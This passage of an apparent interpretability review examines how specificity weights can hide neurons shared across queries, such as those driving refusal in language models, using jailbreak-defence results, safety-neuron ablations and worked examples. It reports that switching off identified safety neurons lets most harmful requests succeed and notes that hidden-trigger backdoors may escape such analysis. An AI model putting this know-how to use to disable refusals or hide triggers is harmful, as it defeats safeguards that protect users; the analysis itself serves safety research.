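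Tripwire compares each neuron's average activation on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 exam questions. It keeps neurons that are more active on the harmful requests than on the ordinary ones, by a margin too large to put down to chance. It then computes

$$\rho = \frac{\mu_{\text{exam}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

and drops every neuron for which $\rho$ is above 0.5. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on ordinary instructions and 1.2 on harmful requests. If it averages 0.3 on exam questions, $\rho$ is 0.1 and it stays. If it averages 0.9, $\rho$ is 0.7 and it goes, because it is probably responding to something other than harm. A neuron that is active on every harmful request can pass this filter easily, so Tripwire does not discount what harmful requests have in common.

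Zhao and colleagues select the remaining neurons that best separate harmful from ordinary requests and fix them at the values they usually have on harmful requests. The model then behaves as if the request were harmful and refuses it. In the main version, a detector triggers this step, so the model is unmodified for most ordinary requests. Fixing 2,500 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B this way cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 33.1% to 0.5%, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.60 to 6.48.

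To test the selection itself, they removed the detector and compared the neurons they had selected with those picked by a linear classifier, which has no filter for general importance.

| Model and selection | Neurons | Attack success | Helpfulness score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 0 | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0.0% |
| Classifier | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
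| Tripwire | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.22 | 8.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, unmodified | 0 | 43.0% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Classifier | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| Tripwire | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |

On Llama 3.1, Tripwire gave nearly the same protection with much less damage. On Llama 2, where the two sets were closer in size, it blocked more attacks but was hardly better on helpfulness and refused more harmless requests. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from changing fewer neurons. The comparison also replaces the whole selection procedure, and Zhao and colleagues do not report results with only the $\rho$ filter removed. Their argument about generally important neurons is plausible, but this experiment does not test it separately.

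They also acknowledge that some neurons "inevitably serve both safety and general functions", which is one reason for the detector. Such a neuron may be part of how the model refuses even if it is a bad one to fix at a constant value.

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) have evidence that a discounted list can still contain neurons that matter for safety. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, they take the top 3% of neurons in each layer on harmful requests and remove any that are also in the top 3% on harmless ones. (*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) does a similar subtraction with regions of a model's weights.) In Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that takes images as well as text, masking the remaining neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 19.6% to 58.4% when the danger was mainly in the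 text. The model's mathematics score was the same as after masking random neurons.

This result strongly supports the discount, at least for this way of comparing inputs. It doesn't show how much the removed neurons contributed to safety, because masking the remaining neurons can't measure that. Even with the remaining neurons masked, the model still resisted about four in ten of the harmful requests.

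### The ratio favours specific neurons by construction

Chen and colleagues discount neurons that appear for many questions, then judge the outcome by dividing the effect on related questions by the effect on unrelated ones. A neuron that matters equally to every question pulls this ratio towards 1, however much it matters. Leaving it out therefore tends to raise the ratio, whether it was a useless neuron for the letter B or provided half of the model's ability to answer questions. A high ratio is evidence that the remaining neurons are distinctive, but whatever the details of the method, it cannot show that nothing important was dropped.

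The averages behind the ratios, given in the appendix to their paper, support a different conclusion. The figures below are for suppression, which is easier to interpret than boosting because a probability cannot fall by more than 100%. The last column is an addition to Chen and colleagues' results. It adapts a measure that Le and Li devised for languages, which accounts for the size of the effect. Their measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the damage to the target divided by the sum of that damage and the worst damage elsewhere, where an improvement counts as no damage. Recall is the damage to the target as a share of its original score. The last column uses the average change on unrelated questions in place of the worst damage elsewhere.

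| Data and selection | Related questions | Unrelated questions | Ratio | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, score alone | −82.8% | −74.1% | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Domain, with weight | −59.3% | −33.6% | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| Domain, with weight and filter | −27.7% | −5.0% | 5.6 | 0.42 |
| Language, score alone | −81.6% | −36.9% | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| Language, with weight | −71.5% | −8.4% | 8.5 | 0.79 |
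| Language, with weight and filter | −56.2% | +1.6% | 36.0 | 0.72 |

The effects on related and unrelated questions both shrink at each step, but the ratio rises because the effect on unrelated questions shrinks faster. On the domain data, the full method keeps only a third of the original effect on the questions it is meant to explain. Some of that loss may occur because the filter leaves fewer neurons to suppress. The full method ranks last on the combined measure for both sets. On that measure, applying no discount works best for school subjects, and using the weight without the filter works best for languages.

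Chen and colleagues provide a good reply to this in another experiment. They counted how often changing the selected neurons flipped the model's answer from right to wrong or the reverse, a measure that involves no unrelated questions. Their main comparison was with Knowledge Neurons, an older method that uses a similar attribution score without the inverse weight. Suppressing that method's neurons lowered the probability of the correct letter by 85.7% on the domain data, three times as much as suppressing QRNCA's did. Yet it flipped only 3.8% of the answers, against 18.2% for QRNCA.

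This is probably because the older method's lists were full of neurons for option letters. Suppressing those neurons makes A, B, C and D all less probable, so the same letter often remains the most probable. If so, much of the effect that the discount removed had nothing to do with knowing the answer, and the combined measure overrates the undiscounted score. Testing QRNCA without its weight and filter would have isolated the discount's effect and made the experiment more convincing.

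Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, found the same problem in a version of QRNCA that they adapted to find neurons for a whole task instead of a single question. They tested it on 300 questions about whether a name refers to a person, a place or something else. Boosting the neurons it found raised the probability of the correct option by 138.9% on average, but also raised the probability of the wrong options by 106.2%. Suppressing them lowered the probability of all four options on 272 of the 300 questions.

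Their remedy is to score neurons by the correct letter's share of the probability that the model gives to the four options. A neuron that promotes all the letters equally then scores about zero on each question, without any count of how often it appears. Boosting the neurons selected by this score raised the correct option by 155.1% and lowered the wrong ones by 22.9%. So a better choice of output can partly replace QRNCA's discount without penalising neurons for being shared.

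Li and colleagues still found shared neurons, which their method selected for more than one of four language tasks, ranging from identifying names to commonsense reasoning. In Baichuan 2 7B, interfering with 100 of these common neurons reduced accuracy by 53.0% on average across the four tasks, almost as much as the 54.2% from interfering with each task's own set. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 38.5% and 51.4%. These common neurons are hard to dismiss as "not critical", which is how Chen and colleagues described theirs. But all four tasks were multiple choice, so some of the neurons may just deal with that format.

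### Refusal has no correct letter

The other objection is that QRNCA would miss neurons that drive refusal even without the discount. Its score measures how much a neuron raises the probability of the correct option letter. Suppose someone rewrote a request for a dangerous recipe as a multiple-choice question, and the model declined to answer. A neuron that drives the refusal makes every letter less likely, so its score would be negative. Only neurons with more than a fifth of the highest score enter a cluster, and the discount applies only to neurons in a cluster, so the refusal neuron would be excluded before the discount was applied.

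The test questions also would not reveal the loss, because a model has little reason to refuse any of the 1,152 questions about school subjects, birthplaces and employers. QRNCA's results are therefore not evidence either way on whether its discount hides refusal.

Neurons that suppress an output can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues looked for neurons that support the correct answer and neurons that work against it. In Llama 2 7B, boosting the neurons that work against it reduced accuracy by 44.6% on average, slightly more than the 42.1% from silencing the ones that support it. A method that keeps only positive scores leaves out all the neurons that work against the answer.

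The obvious fix, which Chen and colleagues did not try, is to choose a different output. Lindsey and colleagues traced refusals from the word "I", which begins Haiku's apologies. QRNCA's formulas would work equally well with the probability of that word in place of a letter. Neurons that drive refusal would then have positive scores and could enter the clusters, where the inverse weight and the 30% cut-off would apply to them.

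## The case that the discount hides what matters

The case against the discount is that, even when a neuron that drives refusal gets into QRNCA's clusters, the weight pushes it back down the ranking. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The mechanisms that govern a model's conduct, such as refusal, act on requests about many topics.
2. The units that make up such a mechanism score highly on most of the queries where it acts.
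3. A specificity weight lowers the score of any unit that scores highly on many queries in the comparison set.
4. Therefore, when the comparison set contains many queries on which the mechanism acts, its units fall in the ranking relative to units that score highly on only a few.

The premise about the weight is true by definition, since a specificity weight discounts units that appear on many lists. The premises about mechanisms and their units are empirical, and either could be false of a particular model. Refusal might consist of separate mechanisms, one for weapons and another for drugs. Or a single mechanism might use different neurons for different topics, in which case no neuron would appear on many lists and the weight would not discount any of them. The argument also assumes that safety researchers care more about the units that fall in the ranking than about the ones that move above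 them.

The harmful-request features in Haiku fit the claim that conduct mechanisms act across topics. *SAFER* (2025) gives some further support by examining a reward model, which scores answers during training so that a language model learns which ones people prefer. *SAFER* compares each SAE latent's total activation over many safe answers with its total over the rejected alternatives, and looks for large differences. The safety-related latents are typically abstract and active across a whole context rather than at single tokens. This doesn't show that they act across topics, however, because a latent could be active throughout every answer about explosives and inactive in every answer about burglary.

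Studies of arithmetic and factual recall, though not of conduct, give better evidence that one mechanism can use the same units wherever it acts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranks neurons separately for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems, and keeps those that rank highly for all three. Ablating these neurons quickly ruins the model's arithmetic, while ablating as many random neurons has little effect. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses English prompts to select 3,000 neurons for a single kind of fact. Ablating them also lowers accuracy on that kind of fact in nearly all of the five other languages tested.

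### A hundred harmful queries

An invented example shows how large the discount can be. Suppose an analyst traces a model's refusals of 100 harmful requests on different subjects and applies QRNCA's inverse cluster weight. One neuron drives refusal in general and appears in 95 of the 100 clusters. Another responds to dangerous chemistry and appears in four. With natural logarithms, their weights are

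$$\ln\frac{100}{95+1} \approx 0.041 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{100}{4+1} \approx 3.00.$$

The refusal neuron needs about 73 times the chemistry neuron's attribution to tie with it. It can never have that much, because QRNCA's one-fifth threshold for entering a cluster means that no neuron in the cluster has five times the attribution of another. In this example, any neuron found in 54 or more clusters ranks below the chemistry neuron whenever they share a cluster, however much the refusal depends on it.

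A neuron found in all 100 clusters even gets a negative weight. The weight is $\ln(100/101)$, or about −0.010, so an attribution score of 0.1 becomes −0.001 and a score of 0.2 becomes −0.002. The more the refusal depends on this neuron, the lower the neuron ranks. The 1 in the denominator causes this, and a small change to the formula would fix it.

Other formulas apply a smaller discount. The "+1" that Spärck Jones defended gives even the most common term a minimum positive weight, so "flow-" kept some weight. The table shows several rules applied to the same neurons.

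| Rule | Neuron in all 100 | Refusal neuron (95) | Chemistry neuron (4) | Attribution the refusal neuron needs to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRNCA's inverse weight | −0.010 | 0.041 | 3.00 | 73 times as much |
| Spärck Jones's 1972 formula | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 times as much |
| $1 + \ln(N/n)$ | 1 | 1.05 | 4.22 | 4 times as much |
| Deletion above 30% | removed | removed | kept | no amount is enough |

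With a floor, a strong shared neuron can still outrank a weak specific one. But of these rules, only $1 + \ln(N/n)$ would let the refusal neuron do so inside a QRNCA cluster, given the limit of five.

QRNCA's 30% cut-off would remove the refusal neuron whatever its weight. Deletion is harsher than weighting but easier to notice, because the deleted neurons form a list that people can inspect. Chen and colleagues did this when they looked up which tokens their deleted neurons promote. A heavily discounted neuron ends up in the final ranking among neurons that barely contribute, with nothing to distinguish it from them.

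Shilov and colleagues discount shared neurons as well as deleting them. They link neurons that often score highly on the same prompts, and correct for "neuron popularity" by measuring how much more often a pair appears together than expected by chance, given how often each neuron appears. They then sort the linked neurons into groups.

Their sorting step can also obscure sharing. Each run puts a neuron in only one group, even if it takes part in several mechanisms, which Shilov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. General functions are also easy to underrate in a list of groups. Grammar accounts for only 2.9% of the groups they classified but 15.3% of the prompts that those groups help explain. For groups tied to a topic, such as football, the figures are 9.0% and 3.0%. (A language model assigned these labels, and some may be wrong.)

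### Neurons shared by ten languages

The argument would be unimportant if shared units contributed little, but *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that they contribute a great deal. The researchers gave BLOOMZ 7B, an open multilingual model, the same questions in ten languages, including English, German, Thai and Turkish. For each question, they counted a neuron as active if its value at the last token of the prompt was above zero.

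Wang and colleagues called a neuron "all-shared" if it was active in all ten translations, "partial-shared" if it was active in several but not all, "specific" if it was active in exactly one, and "non-activated" if it was active in none. They also estimated how far each neuron pushed the model towards the correct answer. The all-shared neurons had the strongest effects in both directions, from +1.85 to −0.94 in English, compared with +0.22 to −0.16 for the partial-shared ones.

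They then set each group to zero and measured accuracy on XNLI, a test in which the model reads one statement and decides whether another is true, false or inconclusive.

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8% | 41.8% | 34.9% |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 52.9% | 40.4% | 36.1% |
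| Specific | 3.12% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 35.3% |
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 36.6% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| Random | 15% | 53.1% | 41.8% | 33.8% |
| Random | 75% | 36.0% | 28.7% | 23.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 91.6%, the figure for German. Turkish accuracy fell by 96%, but the model was hardly better than guessing in Turkish to begin with. When they repeated the test on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, German accuracy fell from 47.6% to 3.6%.

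The all-shared and partial-shared groups were close in size, so size cannot explain the difference between them. The specific group was less than a third as large, which may partly explain why removing it did so little. Removing a random 15% of neurons also did little, so the collapse does not come simply from removing a tenth of the network.

The tests also differed in how many *active* neurons they removed. The all-shared neurons are by definition active on every translation. The specific group pools neurons from ten languages, and only the German ones are active on a German question. If the languages have equal shares, the German neurons are about 0.3% of the network, so removing the all-shared group silences roughly thirty times as many active neurons. The random 15% has the same weakness, because most neurons are inactive on any given question.

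Removing a random 75% of neurons is a better control. It silences about three-quarters of the active neurons, probably similar to the number in the all-shared group, yet it leaves German accuracy at 28.7%. The all-shared neurons therefore seem to matter more than a similar number of active neurons chosen at random.

It is less clear what they matter for. The 3.5% score is far below the one-third that random guessing among the three options would give. The model had probably stopped giving any of the three answers, in which case the score is weak evidence about its ability to judge German sentences.

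The results are also less clear on the other task that Wang and colleagues tested, where the prompt states an invented fact in English and asks about it in another language. Removing the all-shared neurons lowered Russian accuracy from 30.6% to 1.9%, but removing a random 5% of neurons lowered it to 0.8%. Wang and colleagues write that random removal has minimal impact, which is true of their XNLI results but not of these.

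The biggest problem with using this study against specificity weights is that it measured a different kind of sharing. A specificity weight counts how often a neuron recurs across different questions. Wang and colleagues compared translations of the same question, so an all-shared neuron could represent what that question is about, which is the kind of neuron QRNCA is meant to keep. They also found that almost no neuron kept the same type across all the examples in a task, although this test is very strict, since a neuron that is all-shared on 347 of 348 questions still fails it. So the neurons they removed are not necessarily the ones a discount would remove.

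### Later tests

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, avoid several of these problems. They tested 20 models in six languages, and their units are single rows or columns of the models' weight matrices. A unit counts as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set amount on every sentence in a sample of 1,000. It counts as shared if it is related to all six languages. They call the rest of a language's units "exclusive", even those related to five of the six languages.

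The shared and exclusive groups each make up roughly 0.3% of a model, and removing the same number of random units has little effect. The comparison also divides the damage from removing each group by its number of units. In older models, such as the first LLaMA and Qwen1.5, shared and exclusive units mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared units often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones.

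Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It grows exponentially with average prediction error, so "orders of magnitude" makes the contrast sound larger than it is. Still, the contrast is the best evidence from the language studies that a discount can remove something important. The shared units affect the output on thousands of unrelated sentences, so a specificity weight computed over those sentences would rank them lowest. If the trend has continued since Qwen2.5, discounting may also hide more of what matters in current models than in Llama 2, the main model in QRNCA's tests.

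An important unit is not always the best one to change. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained only the exclusive units of Llama 3.1 8B on more text, its score on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 4.0 points. They think the model's shared units had little left to learn. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared units raised the score by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive units.

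Other studies also find that neurons shared by several languages matter, though group size often complicates the comparison. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), switching off a language's specific neurons together with those it shares with some other languages did more damage than switching off the specific ones alone, partly because it removed more neurons. More interestingly, performance in other languages fell only a little, so these neurons were shared without being necessary for every language.

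*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing a group of neurons shared between languages tends to hurt a language more when the group makes up a larger share of that language's neurons. The neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese make up much of both languages' totals, and removing them hurt both badly. The group shared by English, French and Spanish was too small a part of each language's total for its removal to have much effect. The group shared by Indonesian and Vietnamese was an exception, because removing it did substantial damage even though it was small.

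*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) instead measures how well a model's internal states predict brain activity in people understanding their native language. Removing parameters that were important for every language weakened the predictions for English, Chinese and French speakers. Removing parameters specific to one language had a smaller effect, which was greatest when that language was the participants' own.

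### Selecting for high averages

Some researchers do the opposite and look for neurons with high attribution across many datasets. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) does this with MonoBERT, a model that reads a search query and a passage together and judges whether the passage is relevant. It uses a form of integrated gradients to score the model's neurons on eight datasets, ranging from web search to biomedicine.

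They combined the scores in two ways. First, they averaged each neuron's scores across the datasets and took the top 1%. Second, they kept only the neurons in the top 1% on every dataset, which gives a smaller set. For comparison, they also took the top 1% using only MS MARCO, the collection of web searches the model was trained on. They then set the chosen neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model ranked passages on MS MARCO and on LoTTE, a benchmark that covers five other domains.

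| Neurons removed | Loss on MS MARCO | Loss on LoTTE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| Top 1% on average across datasets | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Top 1% on MS MARCO | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| Top 1% on MS MARCO, from non-relevant passages only | 52.1% | 48.4% |
| Top 1% on every dataset, from non-relevant passages only | 12.2% | 8.7% |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. The neurons found by averaging appear to matter, since removing them caused losses and removing random ones did no harm, although the losses were statistically significant on only one of the five LoTTE datasets. But an equally large set of neurons chosen from MS MARCO alone mattered more than three times as much. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the most widely shared neurons were the most important.

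However, the neurons chosen from MS MARCO were hardly specific to it. Removing those that scored highly on its non-relevant passages reduced ranking quality on LoTTE by almost half, with a significant loss in all five domains. So a neuron can be near the top of only one dataset's list and still be important on others. This conflicts with the premise that the units of a general mechanism score highly wherever that mechanism acts. In this model, a specificity weight might have raised the scores of some neurons with very general effects, because they were missing from the other datasets' lists.

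The same team's 2026 follow-up, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, repeated the selection on two sizes of MonoBERT and on MiniLM, a smaller model. It scored neurons by how much they helped the model distinguish relevant from non-relevant passages for the same query. Hardly any neuron in either MonoBERT was in the top 1% on every dataset outside the training domain, while largely the same neurons in MiniLM ranked highest on each. A high average can therefore come from very high scores on a few datasets, and how many shared neurons a discount would affect depends on the model.

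The follow-up did not ablate the neurons it selected, so it adds no evidence about how much they matter. Its ablations instead blocked the flow of information between parts of the input. When information could not flow between the words of the query and passage in any layer, all three models ranked passages no better than chance on data like their training data.

The follow-up did find a reason to be cautious about high averages. In MonoBERT, attention to the markers that separate the query from the passage was prominent in the attribution scores. Other tests suggested that these markers carry little or no information about relevance and mainly absorb spare attention. The follow-up concludes that the scoring method "does not always identify the neurons that are truly meaningful".

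### Parts that everything needs

Defenders of the discount can fairly reply that, in most of these ablations, large damage may show only that the model needs the part to do anything at all. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking a handful of neurons reduced the scores on every task tested to zero. The study concludes that these neurons control core language processing rather than anything specific to the tasks. Finding them would not help explain refusal, because a model that can't produce a sentence can't comply with a request.

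*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse in two models that take images as well as text. At first their answers contained meaningless tokens, but the models still understood most of what they were asked. After more masking, they collapsed completely. Something like this may have happened to BLOOMZ when its XNLI accuracy fell below chance.

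This reply weakens the language studies as evidence but does not refute the argument. The argument requires only that the shared units that matter for safety be discounted along with those that don't. A discount can remove a refusal mechanism at the same time as a great deal of general infrastructure.

Some experiments are less open to the reply because they test more than whether a component is necessary. In the arithmetic study, keeping only the shared neurons and fixing the other late-layer MLP neurons at their averages preserved nearly all the model's accuracy. Attention and the earlier layers were still running, but neurons that only kept the model fluent would not have been enough to get the sums right. How a model fails is also informative. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's harmful-request features, it still wrote fluently, so it does not need those features just to produce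 text.

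## The view that everything depends on the comparison set

Both arguments treat being shared as a property of a unit. On the third view, it is a relation between a unit and a set of queries, so calling a unit "shared" is meaningless without specifying the queries. Whether a unit counts as shared also depends on the threshold. In Li and Subramani's study, heads and blocks that appeared in the circuits for at least 85% of a task's examples made up 60.8% of the average example's circuit. Those that appeared for every example made up 38.5%.

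### The same neurons in a larger collection

Among 100 refused requests, the refusal neuron needed about 73 times the attribution of the chemistry neuron to tie with it. Suppose the analyst adds 9,900 harmless requests, about recipes, spreadsheets and so on, and neither neuron appears in any of their clusters. The counts stay at 95 and 4, but the collection is now a hundred times as large, so QRNCA's inverse weights become

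$$\ln\frac{10{,}000}{95+1} \approx 4.65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{10{,}000}{4+1} \approx 7.60.$$

The refusal neuron now needs only 1.6 times the chemistry neuron's attribution, which is possible because scores within a QRNCA cluster can differ by a factor of up to five. The 30% cut-off also does not remove the refusal neuron, because it appears in fewer than 1% of the clusters.

The table gives the weights for collections of several sizes, each containing the same 100 harmful requests. It also includes two neurons unrelated to harm, one found in half of all clusters and one in every cluster.

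| Harmless requests added | Refusal neuron | Chemistry neuron | Neuron in half the clusters | Neuron in every cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 3.00 | 0.67 | −0.010 |
| 900 | 2.34 | 5.30 | 0.69 | −0.001 |
| 9,900 | 4.65 | 7.60 | 0.69 | −0.0001 |
| 999,900 | 9.25 | 12.21 | 0.69 | −0.000001 |

Adding harmless requests raises the weights of the refusal and chemistry neurons by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays at about 2.95. Their ratio shrinks towards 1, but the chemistry neuron keeps the larger weight however many harmless requests the analyst adds.

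The refusal neuron's weight changes more relative to that of the general infrastructure neuron, which appears in half the clusters. Among harmful requests alone, the infrastructure neuron has about 16 times the weight of the refusal neuron. Adding 9,900 harmless requests gives the refusal neuron almost seven times the weight of the infrastructure neuron. An analyst who traced only refusals would therefore conclude that the weighting hides refusal, even though it makes refusal easier to see in ordinary traffic.

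### Which mechanisms a larger collection helps

Refusal benefits because it acts on one class of input and most of the added queries lie outside that class. Any mechanism confined to a single class, such as medical questions or requests to write code, would benefit for the same reason.

Adding queries doesn't raise the weight of a mechanism that acts on every input, because the number of queries it acts on grows as fast as the collection. Haiku's features for a human-assistant conversation are close to this when every query is a chat. The analyst could give them some weight by adding text that isn't a conversation, such as encyclopedia articles. But if a model had a mechanism for tracking its goals that was active on all text, no collection would give it any weight.

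A rare mechanism gets a large weight only if the collection contains an input that activates it. Nanda's *how to think about activation patching* mentions that GPT-2 Small has neurons for particular tokens in the footer of Etsy's terms and conditions. If one query in 10,000 includes the footer, such a neuron has a weight of 8.52, nearly twice that of the refusal neuron. If none does, the neuron never enters a cluster and has no score to weight. A mechanism that acts on one input in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random collection of 10,000. This matters for hidden triggers, where a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain phrase. The weighting would favour the units behind the trigger only if the collection happened to include that phrase.

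Rankings also shift with the queries in a real model, even when all the queries concern safety. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ranked the neurons of Qwen3 4B on general harmful prompts and again on prompts about suicide. Most of the top 20 neurons were the same on both lists. But the top neuron on the general list was outside the top 500 for suicide, and the top neuron for suicide was 11th on the general list. Ablating the top 50 general neurons changed the form of the model's responses without making them harmful, so the ranking may partly reflect how the model words a refusal rather than whether it refuses.

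### Counting when the behaviour occurs and when it doesn't

Adding harmless queries is a crude remedy because the weight still ignores which queries the model refused. The relevance weight from information retrieval can use that information. Let $p$ be the share of refused queries whose lists include a unit, and $q$ the share of answered queries whose lists include it. The unit's weight is then

$$w = \ln\frac{p(1-q)}{(1-p)q}.$$

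Suppose the model refuses 100 requests and answers 9,900. To make the example more realistic, the refusal neuron also appears for 1% of the answered requests, borderline ones that the model nearly refuses. The chemistry neuron also appears for 1% of the answered requests, because people ask harmless questions about chemistry.

| Neuron | $p$ | $q$ | QRNCA's inverse weight | Relevance weight | $p - q$ |
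|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.01 | 3.94 | 7.54 | 0.94 |
| Chemistry | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4.57 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| In half of all clusters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| In 99% of all clusters | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The inverse weight is still slightly higher for the chemistry neuron. The relevance weight gives the refusal neuron more than five times as much weight as the chemistry neuron. It gives none to neurons that are equally common on both sides of the comparison, so it still discounts infrastructure, but it no longer penalises neurons for being common among refusals.

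In one way, the formula suits language models better than search engines, because an analyst studying refusal can run the model on every query and see which ones it refuses.

The proof behind the formula is about ranking documents, and nobody has proved anything similar about units. A unit's weight measures only how well its presence on a list predicts the behaviour, and a neuron that helps spell out the apology would predict refusal very well. Ablation is still needed to find out what the refusal depends on.

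The usual addition of 0.5 to each count also causes the problem Robertson found in 1981. In this collection, it would give a unit found on all 10,000 lists a weight of −4.59 instead of zero.

### Safety methods that already count this way

Several methods for finding safety neurons use an informal version of this rule. The simplest method measures only $p$. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and calls it a safety neuron if removing it changes the model's internal state by more than a set amount on every harmful query in a collection.

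A specificity weight computed over those queries would rank all of these neurons lowest. Yet when the researchers deactivated them, about 0.5% of the total, the average success rate of harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 4.2% to 87.2%. Deactivating the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. The model's average score on tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell from 36.5% to 34.8%, compared with 35.6% when the random neurons were deactivated. This small loss is surprising, because a neuron the model needs for every sentence would also pass the test of mattering on every harmful query. It suggests that few of the neurons were of that kind.

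The same researchers later used something like $q$. To keep arithmetic training from weakening a model's refusals, they identified the neurons that matter on Wikipedia text and strengthened only the safety neurons outside that group. After the arithmetic training, harmful requests to Llama 2 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 41% without this protection. They say they could not reduce the rate to zero because excluding the overlap left too few safety neurons.

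*SafeSeek* (2026) attributes a slightly different rule to that work. The rule takes the share of harmful queries that activate a neuron and subtracts the share of safe queries that do, which gives $p - q$, the last column of the table. The 2025 paper does not use this rule, but the rule is reasonable. It favours units common to the whole class even more than the relevance weight does. In the example, it gives the refusal neuron 31 times the weight of the chemistry neuron.

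Other methods compare amounts of activation instead of counting appearances. *SEAL* (2026) subtracts a neuron's average activation on benign prompts from its average on harmful ones, and keeps the neurons with unusually large differences in either direction. Tripwire, the jailbreak defence by Zhao and colleagues, ranks neurons by the probability that a random harmful request activates them more than a random ordinary one. A neuron that responds alike to both kinds of prompt scores zero under *SEAL* and one half, which is chance level, under Tripwire.

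In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded harmful requests so that the model would refuse them. For each pair of original and reworded requests, they listed the neurons whose activation rose most in the reworded version, then kept only the neurons that were on every list. Switching these off raised the share of harmful responses by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points.

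But it also cut accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons. A contrast filters out a function only if the comparison examples also use it. Here both requests in each pair were harmful, so the contrast could not reveal that a neuron was also involved in arithmetic. Tripwire's separate set of exam questions is meant to catch such neurons.

### The discount inside a pair of prompts

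Activation patching with a second input works like a specificity weight with a comparison set of two. It gives zero to any unit that behaves the same way in both inputs. The standard IDF formula, applied to the same two inputs, also gives zero to a unit found in both, and it gives $\ln 2$ to a unit found in only one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that recognises political leaders in general, or that determines that the answer should be a country, because the model uses those components equally for both prompts.

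They present this as an advantage, since it lets researchers study one aspect of a prompt while holding the others fixed. In his essay, Nanda likewise describes controlling for shared circuits as the core point of patching. But he advises researchers to check whether they have "accidentally controlled for" aspects of the circuits they care about.

Specificity weighting can keep or cancel the units that drive refusal, depending on the comparison prompt. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to explain how to make a bomb from everyday items and the same request with "model" in place of "bomb". The language model refuses the first and answers the second, so the units that drive refusal should differ between the two. If the harmless request is replaced with one about making a poison, the language model refuses both,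 and whatever drives refusal in general cancels.

Some invented activations show the effect. For simplicity, the slope of the output with respect to each neuron is 1, so each score is the difference in activation.

| Neuron | Bomb | Harmless object | Poison | Score, bomb and harmless object | Score, bomb and poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives refusal | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Responds to explosives | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
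| Responds to how-to requests | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal neuron ranks first with one pair and disappears with the bomb and poison pair, but neither pair is a mistake. The bomb and poison pair is a good way to find out how a model tells one weapon from another, when the output being measured is something like the weapon's name in the refusal. It misleads only if someone takes the result for a full account of how the model handles a request about bombs. A catalogue of circuits built entirely from pairs like this would cover many kinds of dangerous request but never include refusal.

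Even the bomb and harmless-object pair mixes recognising harm with refusing, because the model does both in one case and neither in the other. Yan and colleagues found that a model can recognise harm without refusing. When they let Qwen3 4B reason before answering, its internal states still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. During the reasoning, however, the states for harmful requests it went on to refuse overlapped with those for harmful requests it fulfilled. A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may therefore reveal how a model detects harm but miss what decides whether it complies.

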